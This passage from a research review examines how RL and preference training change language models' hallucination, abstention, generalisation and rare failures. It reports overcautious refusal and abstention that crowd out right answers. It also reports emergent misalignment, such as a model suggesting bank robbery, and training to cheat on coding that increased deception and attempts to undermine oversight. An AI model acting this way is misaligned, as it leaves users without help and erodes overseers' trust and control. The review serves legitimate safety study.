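| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
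| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 57% → 47% |

A small change in the training questions nearly eliminated the failure in the three larger models. The loss of accuracy on solvable problems is harder to judge. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so an eight-point drop is about three problems, though Shi and colleagues averaged eight runs. On four larger tests, Qwen2.5-7B lost at most two points.

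The smallest model hardly learned to refuse, yet its accuracy fell the most on AMC23. Refusing therefore can't be the main cause of its drop, which suggests that some of the other drops on this test are also noise, or come from training on fewer solvable problems.

That model did learn to refuse when 30% of the training problems were unanswerable, turning down about 90% of unanswerable questions with no clear loss of accuracy on solvable ones. With a 10% share, it may have said "I don't know" too rarely at first for training to reinforce it. With a 50% share, its accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 49% to 43%. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems was about 55% with no unanswerable problems in training and 45% when they made up half.

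Under this reward, refusing scores higher on average than answering only if the chance that the problem has no answer is greater than the chance that the model's answer is right. If a model is sure that a problem is solvable but has a 5% chance of solving it, guessing still scores higher than refusing, so the reward doesn't teach the model to admit ignorance in general.

Shi and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions, rose from 1% to 94%. They take this as a sign that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But a model that refused every factual question would score 100% on this test, so a high score isn't enough to show that a model can tell which questions it should refuse.

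### When caution goes too far

Penalizing wrong answers can make a model too cautious. *KARL* (2026) reports that a reward of +1 for right answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers made abstentions rise rapidly early in training, while accuracy fell. Most of the groups of responses that taught the model about abstaining contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, GRPO can only make abstaining more likely. Rewarding only right answers instead drove abstentions to zero.

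*TIAR* (2026) points out that these three rewards fix the threshold at 50%, and proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on how hard the question is for the model. An abstention earns 1 if every attempt at the question fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. The break-even point is still 50%, because at that success rate an attempt and an abstention both earn 0 on average. But the incentives on either side are stronger. Abstaining now earns 2 points more than trying if every attempt fails and 2 points less if every attempt succeeds, up from a difference of 1 point in each case.

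In long answers, a model can avoid errors by leaving things out. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded long answers only if every claim in them was supported, and slightly penalized answers that gave little information. The table shows the effect on Qwen3-4B. Multiplying the number of claims per answer by the share that were correct gives the number of true claims in an average answer, and the remaining claims are false.

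| Test | True claims: before → after | False claims: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore (biographies) | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact (open questions) | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| FACTS Grounding (supplied documents) | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

On biographies, where most of the original claims were false, the trained model made fewer false claims and more true ones. On the other two tests, the original claims were mostly true, and the model lost roughly 30% and 45% of them. When training instead rewarded the number of claims, answers became longer but less accurate.

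A year later, some of the same researchers tried a more specific remedy in *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They gave each question its own rubric of points to cover and trained copies of Qwen3-4B with different rewards. Coverage runs from 0 to 1, and a claim here is any factual sentence.

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported claim | Coverage of the rubric | Claims per answer |
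|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support, rubric and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Rewarding only support made answers safer but less informative, and rewarding only the rubric made them more informative but less safe. A mixed reward, weighted 0.5 for support, 0.4 for the rubric and 0.1 for relevance, made answers both safer and more informative than the starting model's. It did the same for a second model, a Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In creative writing, the support-only reward cut Qwen3-4B's win rate from 20.8% to 10.8%, while the mixed reward raised it to 29.2%.

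The first column is harsh on long answers, since one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 12 claims passes 54% of the time and one with 36 claims passes 16% of the time. The rubric-only reward's longer answers may explain part of its poor result.

The mixed reward didn't help with missing knowledge. When Qwen3-4B wrote biographies from memory, the share with no unsupported claims fell from about 10% to zero. Language models wrote the rubrics and judged the answers in both training and testing, so some of the gain in coverage may come from learning what such judges score highly.

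Counting refusals can also make a model look more careful than it is. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026), three models that handle images refused 14% to 35% of questions that couldn't be answered from the picture. SFT on refusal examples raised this to 88% to 95%. But under some training methods, up to a third of the responses contained both a refusal and an attempted answer.

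None of the trained models refused to describe an ordinary picture, and their accuracy on a general test didn't clearly change. But describing a picture is an easy request, and overcaution is mainly a risk on hard questions that the picture does answer.

### Moving along the trade-off or improving both sides

If training reduces a model's wrong and right answers together, the model may only have become more cautious, whereas fewer wrong answers and more right ones are an improvement on both counts. Which of these seems to have happened often depends on the model used for comparison, as *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows. The paper trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO under each of two rewards, then tested it on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. The two-level reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The three-level reward differed only in giving 0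 for abstaining.

| Test and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| With retrieved documents: before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| With retrieved documents: two-level reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| With retrieved documents: three-level reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| From memory: before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| From memory: two-level reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
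| From memory: three-level reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

When the model had documents to consult, training with the three-level reward raised accuracy and reduced wrong answers compared with the untrained model. Compared with the two-level reward, it lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20.1 points, which is a good trade if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than about 0.18 of a right one. When the model had to answer from memory and couldn't look up missing facts, accuracy fell slightly even compared with the untrained model.

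Another test is whether a model abstains on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. Abstaining at random wouldn't change the share of attempted answers that are right, but *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that this share rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on PopQA, which has factual questions, and from 49.4% to 60.9% on GPQA, which has hard science questions. The model had mostly abstained where it would have been wrong. Overall accuracy still fell, by less than 15% of its original value.

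Before further training, the Llama model already had some of the information it needed to choose between answering and abstaining. Wei and colleagues sampled many answers to each question from this model and took the most common response. As the number of samples grew, accuracy and abstentions rose and wrong answers fell. Ordinary SFT and reinforcement learning for accuracy largely removed this ability to abstain. Rewarding abstention may therefore partly preserve an ability the model already had.

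Models also seem to learn when to abstain faster than they learn to answer. In the 2025 experiments by Wang and colleagues, an abstention on a short question earned 0.1, which sets the threshold for answering at 10%. Wrong answers from one model, MiMo-7B, fell sharply in the first 40 training steps. Its accuracy barely changed during those steps and rose clearly only after wrong answers had levelled off.

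The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on training questions from the TriviaQA quiz. By the end, its right answers on TriviaQA had risen from 33.7% to 45.4%, and its wrong answers had fallen from 65.9% to 28.9%. On SimpleQA, which they had not used in training, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%.

### Are the side effects of RLVR avoidable?

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the "RLVR tax" is "neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR". The term covers a wider set of costs than the hallucination tax, including overconfidence, poorer instruction-following and risks to safety and privacy. They compare ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the same families on factual questions. The accuracy figures cover only questions that all the compared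 models attempted. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Chat model → reasoning model trained with RL | Questions not attempted | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,136 → 103 | 12.5% → 10.0% | 0.598 → 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2,492 → 63 | 17.4% → 17.1% | 0.591 → 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 480 → 81 | 27.5% → 34.6% | 0.496 → 0.317 |

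The reasoning models attempted far more questions in every family. But Qwen models that had learned to reason by SFT alone attempted about as many, leaving 102 and 76 questions unanswered, which supports the claim that the problem isn't unique to RLVR. The DeepSeek comparison somewhat supports the claim that the problem isn't inevitable, since R1 was more accurate and better calibrated than V3. But R1 also abstained much less, and its accuracy on the additional questions it attempted was only modest. V3 and R1 differ in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the improvement.

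Tu and colleagues recommend rewarding correctness, support from sources and well-judged abstention together, and reporting abstentions and calibration alongside accuracy. The experiments with unanswerable problems and three-level rewards are better evidence that this can work, because they changed the questions or the reward while keeping the starting model the same. They show that developers can avoid most of the loss of abstention, though accuracy was usually a little below what training for accuracy alone achieved.

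Developers' choices about what to reward may therefore explain much of the pattern Zhou and colleagues found in earlier model families, where wrong answers replaced avoided questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that the size of the reward for abstaining controls the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers without severely reducing accuracy, particularly in larger models.

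### One model for many thresholds

A fixed reward trains a model to use one confidence threshold for answering, but a doctor and a quiz player need different ones. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, as some exams do in their instructions. A single model could then be the best at every threshold, whereas without a stated threshold, only a model that is always right could be best for everyone. The researchers want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because adding a few hallucination tests would do little to offset the many benchmarks that reward guessing.

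An earlier attempt to train such a model failed, and the model gave wrong answers about as often whatever threshold the prompt set. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to GRPO, which computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If half of a group's answers are wrong and half are abstentions, the rewards are −λ and 0, where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Their mean is −λ/2 and their standard deviation is λ/2, so the advantages are −1 and +1 whether the penalty is 0.1 or 9. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

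He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. This made the penalties for high thresholds dominate training, so the researchers gradually scaled down all the rewards for those thresholds. Scaling the rewards for all three outcomes by the same number doesn't change when answering is the better choice. At the end of training, a right answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t.

As the threshold stated in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model's abstentions rose from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks, and the share of its attempted answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%. Multiplying these averages suggests that right answers fell from roughly 55% to 41% of all questions, and wrong answers from 26% to 10%. The model lost almost as many right answers as it avoided wrong ones, and even at the 90% threshold, its accuracy on attempted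 answers fell short of the 90% the user had asked for.

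## How far does reliability spread beyond the cases trained on?

Developers can train a model on only a tiny share of what people will ask it. The third part of the asymmetry claim is that reliability stays concentrated in the tasks and prompts where developers applied the reward. This seems mostly true of skills, such as solving mathematics problems, but it is often false of conduct, such as refusing requests or giving harmful advice.

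### Gains inside and outside the trained domain

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, medicine and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the domains a model's training covered and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere.

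Individual models varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 got worse even in their own domain, and the average gain there would disappear without the two largest gains. The largest, 30 points, came from a pretrained code model that solved 0.5% of the problems in an easy programming test before training and 76.8% after. That improvement probably came more from learning to give answers in a usable form than from learning to program. The same model's score on a set of legal questions fell from 61.7% to 17.5%. The median change, which is less sensitive to such extremes, was a gain of 1.7 points inside the trained domain and a loss of 2.5 points outside it.

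Because these models differ in many ways, Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. None of the copies improved significantly outside its domain. The table shows the results for the copy trained on mathematics, including two variations on the main setup.

| Starting model and method | Change in mathematics | Change elsewhere |
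|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | +3.1 points | −1.8 points |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO (a variant of GRPO) | +4.0 points | −1.3 points |
| Llama 3B, GRPO | +6.5 points | +1.4 points |

The Llama model also improved outside mathematics, but much less than it did in mathematics. The small losses in the Qwen models fit the earlier finding that reinforcement learning mostly preserves abilities it doesn't train.

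Gains from training may not extend even to other problems in the same domain. In the copy trained on knowledge questions, the average reward rose by 71% during training, but accuracy on the knowledge benchmarks fell, from 52.0% to 41.4% on the finance test, for example. Hu and colleagues suggest that gains carry over when two tasks need similar steps of reasoning, as mathematics and programming do, and that law and medicine have less in common with each other. Because the benchmarks measure only accuracy, we can't tell from them whether a particular kind of error became rarer across domains.

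### Which errors a starting model keeps

Within a single domain, training also fixes some errors and leaves others. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) studied whether it is possible to predict which errors training will fix. The study covers 18 post-training runs, eight starting from the Qwen model that Hu and colleagues used and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model. Most of the trained models came from different research groups.

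Duan drew up to 256 answers to each competition problem from the starting models and 64 from each trained model. Duan focused on problems that a starting model solved occasionally, but no more than about 10% of the time, and measured how much training raised the success rate on each.

If a signal predicts these gains poorly, either the signal is weak or the gains are mostly chance. To tell these apart, Duan calculated a noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation with the average gains that one could expect from any signal available before training. The calculation splits the runs into two halves, averages the gains on each problem within each half, and finds the correlation r between the two sets of averages. An average over all the runs is more reliable than an average over half of them, and a standard formula estimates its reliability, R:

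R = 2r / (1 + r), noise ceiling = √R

If the halves correlate at 0.68, for example, R is 0.81 and the noise ceiling is 0.9.

The ceiling was about 0.9 for both starting models, even when Duan left out runs with a shared lineage. So groups that began with the same model but used different data and algorithms tended to fix the same problems. But on 152 problems that both starting models sometimes solved, the average gains correlated at only 0.25 between the two. The starting model therefore seems to heavily influence which problems training fixes. For the first model, labels describing each problem's topic, number of steps and similar features explained only 2% of the predictable variation. Some of the disagreement between the two models may come from the test's token limits, which were 31,744 per answer for the first and only 3,072 for the second.

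The best signal available before training was the success rate of a larger model from the same family, which correlated with a run's gains at 0.52 and 0.45 for the two starting models. A signal with correlation ρ explains a share ρ²/R of the predictable variation, so these correlations explain 30% and 24% of it. The starting model's own success rate, which developers often use to choose training problems, had lower correlations of 0.19 and 0.29. The gains of a single already-trained model predicted a new run's gains better than any of these signals.

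A single run's gains can be hard to predict even when the ceiling for predicting the average gain is high. For the first starting model, 28% of the variation in a single run's gains was common to all its runs and 67% was specific to the run. For the second, the shares were 36% and 57%. The small remainder came from sampling. Admissions of failure similarly drifted when Feng and colleagues repeated the same training.

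If the pattern holds for larger models, developers who start from the same pretrained model may well leave similar gaps. A second opinion would then be more useful from a model built on a different pretrained model. Success rates after training were easier to predict than gains, because a model that starts out stronger on a problem usually ends up stronger on it. Signals explained 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in success rates. Measuring the starting model therefore gives a developer some information about the errors that will remain, but it can't replace testing the finished model. That is a further problem for the strong form of the asymmetry.

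### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Trained conduct seems to carry over to new kinds of cases much more than trained mathematical skill does. In the experiments described earlier, adding unanswerable mathematics problems to training also made one model refuse nearly all unanswerable factual questions, and penalties for cheating seem to have kept GPT-6 Astra from attacking planted targets.

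Minor habits can spread in the same way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a reward, intended for an optional ChatGPT personality called Nerdy, that turned out to favour metaphors about creatures. Mentions of goblins and gremlins then rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality as in answers with it. OpenAI adds that a habit can spread further if developers reuse the affected answers in later training.

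Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with deliberately insecure answers, and it began to give malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with bad advice on a single subject, such as health or car maintenance. They tested the models on 44 prompts covering a range of topics. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on good advice had no such effect, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

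Reinforcement learning can also cause broad misalignment, as Wang and colleagues found when they trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A score carries far less information than a written example, which suggests that the training strengthened a pattern the model already contained.

Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to study versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after fine-tuning. One feature responded most strongly to text from morally dubious characters, and it was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Artificially strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that training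 on bad car advice strengthens its imitation of a bad one, which affects its answers on every subject.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in models that had been behaving well. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

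Reliability spreads broadly but unevenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, scored fine-tuned models on more than 1,400 ordinary user questions and compared each score with the pretrained model's score on the same question. The average correlation was about 0.30, so the pretrained model's scores explain roughly 9% of the variation. As in Duan's study, the pretrained model has some influence on where errors appear, but not enough to predict them well.

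These experiments used training data that no responsible developer would choose. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, even mild misalignment appeared only when at least about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Training a model to cheat on real coding tasks, which is closer to what happens by accident, increased deception and attempts to undermine oversight but did not make the model broadly malicious.

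Good conduct also spreads beyond the cases trained on. Wang and colleagues started with a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. After they trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers on their test were misaligned. Training on a similar amount of good health advice instead brought the rate down to 0.5%. But although its general conduct had recovered, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

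Training on conduct probably spreads further than training on skills because a pretrained model can already refuse, or imitate a villain, on almost any subject. Training only has to make that response more likely. Practice at mathematics doesn't supply the knowledge needed to answer a legal question. If this is right, penalizing bad conduct can make a model more reliable in situations the training never covered. The effect can also spread too far, as the needless refusals in earlier experiments did.

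### Is a suppressed behaviour gone or only avoided?

Researchers can examine a network's weights to see what a penalty has changed. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small early model, less toxic. On 1,199 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

At each layer, a language model adds up many fixed vectors, each multiplied by an activation that depends on the text so far. Some of these vectors raise the probability of insults and swear words. Lee and colleagues found that DPO left these toxic vectors practically unchanged. Many tiny changes elsewhere in the network shifted its internal state, so the same prompts activated the toxic vectors less. They described the model's old abilities as "not removed, but rather bypassed". To test this, they made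 seven of the toxic vectors easier to activate, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458.

Later work supports the main conclusion but not the details. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B. In each pre-DPO model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons (the units that control these vectors) to their post-DPO values, which reproduced only about 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity.

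The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. After DPO, slightly more than half of the neurons contributed less to toxicity and the others contributed more, with a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues copied the activations of all the neurons that now contributed less, they reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model. The vectors themselves had again hardly changed. So the original abilities seem to survive, but no small group of neurons suppresses them on its own.

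Other training methods may not suppress errors as DPO does. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied six methods, including DPO, to three small models that had already learned to follow instructions. It measured how easily a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. GRPO made this easier and PPO changed it little, while DPO made it harder in two of the three models. These differences are a good reason not to generalise from DPO, although a classifier's success doesn't show what causes a model's behaviour.

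If a behaviour remains in the network, later training may bring it back. Jailbreaks and other unusual prompts may also bring it back, partly because of the shallow alignment described earlier. A model with a low error rate on one set of prompts may therefore have a much higher rate on others.

### Rare in tests, common in use

A rare failure can matter even without an adversary. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), deployed models handle billions of queries a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries will occur about 1,000 times in every billion.

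Ordinary tests are far too small to find a failure that occurs once in a million answers. A test with one answer to each of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would take about three million prompts. If a model answers 3,000 prompts without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to a million failures in a billion queries.

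Jones and colleagues get more information from each prompt by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to that prompt shows the failure. A prompt might produce a safe answer in every test and still have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a dangerous one. The total risk depends heavily on the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, so their method forecasts how high the maximum will be as the number of prompts grows.

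It first converts each probability p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises as the failure becomes more likely. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, there is often a simple relationship between a score and its rarity. If one prompt in n has a score above ψ, then approximately

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger values of n. In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The line through these two points gives the other rows of the table.

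| Prompts | Chance that the worst one produces the failure |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

No prompt in the original test would have looked dangerous. But someone who sent a million prompts and kept retrying the worst one would probably see the failure within a few dozen attempts.

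The tests covered several Claude models and mostly used requests for dangerous information. Using 100 to 1,000 prompts, the method forecast how likely the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce the unwanted output. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to the scores. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than a factor of ten.

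Very small probabilities are also hard to measure, because a few hundred answers to a prompt are too few to detect a one-in-a-million chance. So in most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model, which leaves out the many other ways of wording the same information. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, they forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

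The forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test contained, whereas a billion prompts is a million times as many as a test of 1,000. They also assume that later prompts resemble those in the test, but people trying to cause a failure will change their prompts when the first ones don't work, and ordinary users find new uses for a model.

A developer also has to decide which failure to measure before forecasting it. Developers are more likely to think of the failures they already penalise, so they may neglect the ones that training has done least to reduce. Internal features might help detect failures that nobody has thought to test for. When Wang and colleagues made only 5% of the training examples bad, their misalignment test still detected nothing, but the feature linked to dubious characters was already clearly more active. It was also more active in the model trained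 to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the same test. However, the researchers had found this feature by studying misbehaviour they already knew about, so it's unclear how well the approach would work for an unknown failure.
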